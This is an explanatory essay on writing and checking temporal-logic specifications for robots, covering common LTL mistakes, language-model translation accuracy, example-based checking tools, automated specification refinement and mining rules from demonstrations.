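Suppose a hospital robot must dispense a drug exactly once, and $d$ is true at any step when it dispenses a dose. A natural attempt is

$$\mathsf{F}(d \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg d)$$

or "at some point the robot dispenses a dose, and from the next step on it never does so again". Now let the robot dispense at step 3 and again at step 7. At step 3 the bracket is false, because another dose follows. At step 7 it is true. "Eventually" needs only one such step, so the trajectory satisfies the formula and the patient gets two doses. A hundred doses would satisfy it too, as long as one of them is the last. The correct formula is

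$$\neg d \;\mathsf{U}\; (d \wedge \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg d)$$

which forbids any dose before the step at which the bracket becomes true. The first dose is at step 3, so the bracket would have to be true there, and it isn't.

Greenman and colleagues asked the same question about a red light that is on in exactly one state. Four of the researchers' answers treated "eventually" as if it meant the first occasion, and a published robotics paper makes the same assumption. Another part of the surveys asked whether a sequence of states satisfies a formula. People did better at this, but Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers and again found signs that violations were harder to recognise.

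### Language models as translators

An operator who cannot write LTL can ask a language model to do it. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) used three sets of English instructions to test two of the strongest models and a small translator of their own that runs on the robot. A translation counts as correct if exactly the same sequences satisfy both it and the reference formula.

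| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit places, move objects, take photos | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested conditions about colours | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands to a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

For two of the three sets, the small translator answers multiple-choice questions about the instruction, such as whether it names a place to avoid, and a fixed program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested formulas, the translator chooses one symbol at a time from a list of legal ones. Both methods produce only well-formed formulas, so all the translator's errors are errors of meaning, which a syntax checker cannot detect. These errors make up 20, 34 and 5 per cent of its output on the three sets.

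Accuracy depends heavily on how complicated the formula is. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, tested five slightly older models on 5,900 sentences. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 68 per cent correctly without examples in its prompt, and every model did worse as the formulas became larger or more deeply nested. Many of these formulas are stranger than anything an operator would want, because a program generated them at random. The wording of the English sentences also caused some of the errors. Bayat and colleagues rewrote 29 per cent of the paraphrased sentences after inspecting them, which raised the average success rate by about ten percentage points.

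Opus 4.7 correctly translated into formulas only 48 per cent of the instructions for a vehicle moving among coloured regions. Bayat and colleagues then gave correct translations to a synthesis tool, which found a controller for 97 per cent of those it could handle. Every controller satisfied its formula, but the tool has no access to the original instruction, so it would satisfy a wrong formula just as reliably.

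A translator can also get the logic right but apply it to the wrong things. If an operator says "never enter the east dock" and the formula forbids the west dock, the robot can still enter the east dock. *GinSign* (2025) scores logical structure separately from whether the symbols refer to the correct parts of the system. Lang2LTL, an earlier translator, almost always got the logical structure right. When the symbols also had to be correct, its accuracy was 74 per cent for traffic lights, 59 per cent for search and rescue, and 39 per cent for a warehouse.

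Better prompts help to some extent. Small models in *LTLGuard* (2026) made fewer errors of meaning when a grammar restricted their output and the prompt included relevant examples.

### Checks that need no human judgement

Software can catch some wrong formulas without knowing what the engineer intended. It can translate a formula into a Büchi automaton and search for a reachable loop that passes through an accepting state. If there is none, no trajectory satisfies the formula, and the engineer has probably written contradictory requirements. If the same search on the formula's negation finds no such loop, every trajectory satisfies the original formula, so it doesn't constrain the robot.

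These checks are worth running even for experts. Greenman and colleagues describe one common wrong answer, G(red) U ¬red, as unsatisfiable, but under the standard meaning of "until", a light that is off at the start satisfies it because ¬red is already true. A program would have found that example in a fraction of a second.

*Vacuity checking* tests whether a system satisfies a rule only trivially. For example, the robot arm that must stop when a person enters its cell satisfies that rule trivially if nobody ever enters. The checker replaces "the arm stops" with something that is always false. If the system still satisfies the rule, then nobody ever enters the cell in the model. This check would not necessarily flag the robot that never leaves its charger, since that robot does keep satisfying "charger".

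The first dose formula passes the tests for contradiction and triviality, because one dose satisfies it and an endless series of doses violates it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) accordingly measures the share of translations that pass such tests separately from the share that mean the right thing. Researchers measure the second share by comparing each translation with a correct reference formula, which an operator with a new instruction doesn't have.

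Another approach is to translate the formula back into English. Bayat and colleagues' system does this with fixed rules, and the user must approve the translation before the system builds a controller. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) uses a language model to write the translation and a language-model judge to score how well it matches the original instruction. Translating back should catch a missing condition or a wrong time limit. It is less likely to catch the error that allows a second dose, because "eventually the robot dispenses a dose and never does so again afterwards" sounds right to anyone who has made that mistake. English text did not help the capture-the-flag players, and Bayat and colleagues have not yet measured how many errors their users catch.

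### Examples that tell two formulas apart

Trajectories are easier to judge than formulas, provided that somebody chooses the right ones. Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, present a tool called PICK that does the choosing. It starts with several candidate formulas, for example from a language model. For two candidates $A$ and $B$, it searches for a sequence that satisfies

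$$A \wedge \neg B$$

and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. With the two dose formulas as $A$ and $B$, the search returns a sequence with at least two doses. A nurse who has never seen a temporal operator can reject it. Each answer counts for or against every candidate, and a candidate drops out after two votes against it.

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on three problems from earlier studies, with 50 crowdworkers who did not need to know any LTL. The crowdworkers ended up with the correct formula 56 per cent of the time. In the earlier studies, people trained in LTL wrote correct formulas for the same problems 43 and 44 per cent of the time. Most of the advantage came from the red-light problem. The comparison also favours PICK, because the correct formula was always among the candidates, while the trained participants had to write their own.

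In a separate experiment with text-matching patterns, participants had to find a pattern for valid calendar dates, but all four candidates were wrong. Only 26 per cent of those who read the patterns rejected all four, compared with 66 to 70 per cent of those who judged examples. Judging examples can also lead people to reject a correct candidate. In an experiment on access rules, one candidate was correct, but people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to reject them all. Rejecting every candidate usually means starting again, which is inconvenient but safer than using a wrong rule.

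PICK draws its examples from the differences between candidates, so a mistake that all the candidates share can go unnoticed. Engineers can also look for examples near the boundary between satisfying and violating a single formula. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating trajectories that only just satisfy the specification, with very low positive robustness, and showing them to people. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that displays example signals for an STL formula. Its developers, despite their background in logic, found it useful for checking their own formulas for dangerous driving situations, but they report no measurements.

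All of this depends on the formula being precise. A program can't search the negation of "Give the drug once" or of the vaguely worded safe-distance law, but the dose formula either permits a second dose or forbids it, so a search can find the mistake. Somebody still has to run the search, look at the sequence and know that two doses are wrong. The best figure for people doing this in LTL is 56 per cent on three short problems, which is far too low to rely on for a hospital robot.

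The mine rover has even less protection, because its translator works without asking the operator any questions. About one test command in 22 produced a formula with the wrong meaning, and the rover's tasks include blasting. Engineers can reduce the risk by validating the eleven families of formula patterns in advance, with as many examples as they like. The translator could still choose the wrong pattern or the wrong place, so the operator should at least see where the rover plans to go before a blast.

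## Specifications learned from demonstrations or refined after training fails

People make mistakes when they write formulas and often miss mistakes when they read them, so several groups let software write or revise the specification using recorded behaviour. The specification then comes late, although Manganaris and colleagues call it the starting point for every roboticist who wants to apply formal methods. This goes against the advice to write the specification before training, but it is compatible with the logical claim that a verdict needs a specification.

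### A specification too coarse to learn from

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that takes a specification that is correct but gives the learner too little guidance, and rewrites it after training has failed. AutoSpec works with SpectRL, a language that builds tasks from steps of the form "reach this region without leaving that one", joined by "then" and "or". The learning algorithm trains a separate policy for each step.

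In one example, a robot in a building with nine rooms must reach a middle region and then the goal, with a separate policy for each step. Part of the middle region is a trap that the robot can't leave. Suppose the region is 10 metres wide and the trap takes up the first 4 metres. The first policy succeeds as soon as the robot enters the region, so it isn't trained to avoid the trap, and the second policy fails whenever the robot starts there. AutoSpec records runs of the second policy and looks for a straight boundary between the starting points that led to the goal and those that didn't. If it puts the boundary at 4 metres, the middle region shrinks to the other 6 metres, and the first policy has to learn to reach that part.

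AutoSpec can change a step in five ways, and tries them roughly in this order:

| Change | How AutoSpec makes it | Problem in the nine-room test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink the target | keeps the part that recorded runs reached | part of the goal region is in a blocked room | 15% → 85% |
| Enlarge the area to avoid | adds the places where runs failed | the shortest route uses a dangerous passage | 30% → 75% |
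| Add a waypoint | uses the midpoints of successful runs | the route is too long for one policy | 20% → 90% |
| Shrink the step's starting region | keeps the part from which runs succeeded | some starting points cannot lead to the goal | 40% → 80% |
| Add a detour | goes through another region in the specification | the direct route is blocked | 0% → not stated |

Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any trajectory satisfying the new specification also satisfies the old one. The smaller regions lie inside the old ones. A waypoint or detour adds a stop, but the robot must still reach the old target without leaving the old safe area. A policy that satisfies the new specification with probability 0.85 therefore satisfies the old one with probability at least 0.85.

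A robot could satisfy the old specification but violate the new one, for example by crossing the middle region at 4.5 metres if AutoSpec had put the boundary at 5 metres. The new specification helps with training, but the old one remains the standard for judging the policy. AutoSpec fits its regions to what the policy did, but it can only make the requirement stricter, unlike the engineer who sets a following distance of 15 metres after watching a car keep 18.

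The theorem is weaker than it may sound, because an impossible specification would also meet its condition. It doesn't correct omissions either. If the engineer forgot to forbid a room, the new specification may allow that room too.

In simulated buildings with 100 rooms and randomly placed walls and regions, AutoSpec raised the success rate from about 20 per cent to 50 or 60 per cent (the paper gives both figures). The average run took 390 seconds instead of 240. Ambadkar and colleagues calculate such success rates by multiplying the rates of the separate steps. This could overstate the success of complete runs if one policy tends to leave the robot in a part of a region where the next policy performs badly.

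AutoSpec also needs some successful runs to learn from. With a second learning algorithm, which divided its training among all the steps at once, some steps never succeeded and AutoSpec could not refine them. AutoSpec only handles tasks that end, which excludes the office patrol.

### Mining a formula from examples

AutoSpec starts from a specification that somebody has written. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes the alternative, *specification mining*, which learns a specification from examples of good and sometimes bad behaviour.

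Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, state the usual problem as finding the smallest formula that the good runs satisfy and the bad runs violate, perhaps with a few exceptions. The bad runs are needed to rule out the trivial formula "true", and the preference for small formulas keeps the program from just listing the good runs and rejecting everything else.

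Recordings can also be wrong, for example when a sensor misses an event. Fahim and colleagues accept a formula if each recording can be made to fit it with at most a chosen number of changes. If that number is too large, their program can treat a real violation as a recording error.

Even perfect recordings often fit more than one formula. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, use a robot that picks up objects and delivers them. Suppose the program has one good run and one bad run, and considers these two formulas:

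$$A = \mathsf{G}(\text{pickup} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{deliver})$$
$$B = \mathsf{G}(\text{pickup} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}(\neg\text{pickup}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{deliver}))$$

$A$ requires a delivery at some point after every pickup. $B$ also forbids another pickup before that delivery.

| Run | $A$ | $B$ |
|---|---|---|
| Good example: pickup, then delivery | satisfied | satisfied |
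| Bad example: pickup and delivery at the same step | violated | violated |
| New run: pickup, pickup, delivery | satisfied | violated |

The robot may end the new run with a parcel still on board, but the run satisfies $A$ because one delivery comes after both pickups. The two examples give no reason to prefer either formula.

Roy and Huang's program searches for such a run and asks the user to label it. PICK does something similar with a few candidate formulas, but Roy and Huang's program keeps every formula up to a chosen size that fits the labels so far, sometimes millions of them. When it compared all the remaining formulas, it identified all 36 test formulas, using on average fewer than seven labels beyond the first ten. In these tests, a program that never made a mistake stood in for the user, and the right formula was always within the size limit.

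Sometimes two formulas agree on every run the robot can perform. This happens with $A$ and $B$ when the robot has room for only one parcel, because it never picks up a second before delivering the first. The choice between them starts to matter when an engineer uses the mined formula for a robot that can carry more parcels.

### What a finite recording leaves open

Suppose a recording shows a robot returning to its charger after each of ten trips. "Keep returning to the charger for ever" fits the recording, but so does "return to the charger exactly ten times". A recording of twenty trips would rule out exactly ten returns, but it would still fit "return exactly twenty times". A preference for small formulas would favour "for ever", which may well be right, but that preference comes from the program's designers, not the recording.

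Many mining programs avoid the question by judging formulas only up to the end of the recording. As with the truncated trajectories described earlier, "keep returning to the charger" and "eventually stay at the charger" then become equivalent on any recording with at least one step. Roy and Huang's test formulas include both patterns.

A finite amount of data can be enough if the task's complexity is limited. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer a reward machine from a policy that is optimal for it. If the robot behaves differently in the same place after two different histories, those histories must have led to different machine states. For instance, the patrol robot sometimes heads for office 1 and sometimes for office 2 from the point halfway between them, so its machine needs at least two states. A solver then looks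 for the smallest machine in which the two histories in every such pair lead to different states.

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026), by the same researchers, extends the method to unknown labels and proves that histories of up to $|S|u^2$ steps are enough, where $|S|$ is the number of robot states and $u$ is the maximum number of machine states. For a grid of 25 cells and at most three machine states, that is 225 steps. Any longer history must repeat some combination of cell, true machine state and learned machine state, and removing the steps between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination.

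The method needs the policy's action probabilities after every possible history of up to that length, which is far more information than a few demonstrations contain. Somebody who knows the task also has to supply the limit $u$. Even then, several machines can make the same policy optimal, and the data cannot show which one the robot was following.

### Mined rules for a robot arm

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) mined formulas for four simulated tasks from 20 or 100 demonstrations per task. In the hardest task, a gripper tilts a thin peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact.

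The method assumes that the task's reward is known and that the demonstrator gives up some of it to respect an unknown rule. A genetic algorithm searches for formulas that express this rule, favouring those that all the demonstrations satisfy and that as many earlier robot runs as possible violate. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn the most reward under the best formula, and the policy's runs are added to those that the next formula should reject. However, if the robot finds a legitimate shortcut that no demonstrator used, the method will favour formulas that forbid it.

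Cho and colleagues had written the true rules themselves, so they could check how often runs that satisfied a mined formula broke the true rule:

| Task | Demonstrations | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Press on a surface only between two points | 100 | 0% |
| Insert the peg while keeping contact | 100 | 11.2% |

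Each row comes from one example formula. The first task's formula looks almost the same as the true rule, with distances that differ by less than a tenth. But a robot that starts inside the green region satisfies the mined formula immediately and can then drive through red, which the true rule forbids.

Cho and colleagues then trained new policies under the mined formulas in unfamiliar surroundings. For the peg, they used holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, although the demonstrations had covered only tilts of up to 10 degrees either way. The policies broke the true rule for at least one time step in 63.3 per cent of runs. The 11.2 per cent in the table suggests that most of these violations came from policies disobeying the mined formula rather than from errors in the formula.

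A real Panda arm also inserted the peg into holes at three new angles, after four hours of training for each. Cho and colleagues give no success rates for these trials.

### Inferring a reward instead

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function under which the recorded behaviour would be optimal. It has a similar ambiguity. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so the method needs another rule for choosing a reward.

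A learned reward can capture how strongly a demonstrator prefers one route to another, which a yes-or-no formula cannot. But as with a hand-written reward, an engineer cannot tell from the total whether the robot broke a particular rule. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning also has no memory of earlier steps, although inferring a reward machine adds that memory. Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* that learned rewards are tied to the training environment.

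Cho and colleagues' results support that objection. In unfamiliar surroundings, the five competing methods, two of which used inverse reinforcement learning, broke the true rules in more than 85.9 per cent of runs on every task, with one exception. One of the inverse reinforcement learning methods broke them less often on the pressing task, where the robot often avoided violations by getting stuck at the start. The comparison is biased towards mining, though, because all the true rules were temporal-logic formulas.

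Watanabe and colleagues combine the two approaches by learning an automaton with a probability on each transition. The automaton determines which runs complete the task, and the probabilities record what the demonstrator usually did. They generated 1,000 demonstrations of an underwater robot that had to visit both a shipwreck and a school of fish, and usually visited the wreck first. The learned probabilities were within 0.02 of the true ones. When the researchers moved the fish into the robot's path to the wreck, the planned route visited the fish first, which still completed the task.

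### Why show a robot what to do?

People can often do tasks they cannot specify. Somebody who wipes tables every day knows how hard to press, but probably couldn't give the force as a number. In the pressing task, Cho and colleagues' method recovered a minimum force of 1.66, where the true value was 1.6. Demonstrations may also include precautions the demonstrator wouldn't think to mention.

Writing a formula is hard even for people with training, such as the researchers in the LTL survey. Roy and Huang argue that users who cannot write one may still be able to judge whether a run is acceptable. Engineers can also treat a mined formula as a first draft, testing it with examples and correcting it before they rely on it.

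This is a good reason to mine specifications from people who do the job well, but not from the policy that engineers want to check.

### A policy judged by its own behaviour

Suppose recordings show a learned policy following lorries at 108 km/h with a gap that never falls below 18 metres. A program that treats these recordings as good examples might produce the rule "always keep a gap of at least 18 metres". The policy satisfies this rule in every recording because the program derived the rule from them. With the braking figures used earlier and a one-second reaction time, the safe distance is 41.25 metres, but the program could not infer that from the recordings.

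The mined rule is still useful for detecting changes in the policy. If the next version follows at 12 metres, the rule will flag the difference, but it won't show which version is wrong.

Recordings of people can have the same problem. If Maierhofer and colleagues had learned the minimum gap from the German motorway recordings, treating every driver as a good example, even the drivers who broke the paper's safe-distance rule would have satisfied the learned one.

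Avoiding this circularity requires evidence that could have counted against the policy, such as a traffic law, a record of accidents, or the judgement of somebody who labels runs that the policy never produced. In AutoSpec, the original specification serves as this evidence, because the policy can still fail it.

Watanabe and colleagues learned a specification from five demonstrations on a grid with lava, water, a drying carpet and charging stations. The robot had to reach a charger but was not allowed to charge while wet. The learning program has a setting that controls how far it simplifies the automaton. At a low value, the program learned that a wet robot must visit the carpet before charging, but at a high value it learned only "reach a charger", which allows a wet robot to charge. Both specifications fit the five demonstrations, and Watanabe and colleagues call the choice of setting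 an open problem.

They then wrote a safety formula by hand. It forbids entering lava, and it forbids charging after touching water until the robot has visited the carpet or spent ten steps drying. With this formula as a constraint, the program learned the drying rule from the same five demonstrations, even at the high setting.

The low setting had produced a different mistake. In every demonstration that included the carpet, the robot happened to reach the charger one step after leaving the carpet, so the program made that a requirement. A safety formula cannot correct this, because the requirement is unnecessary but not unsafe. To remove it, somebody has to demonstrate the robot leaving the carpet and taking a few more steps before it charges.
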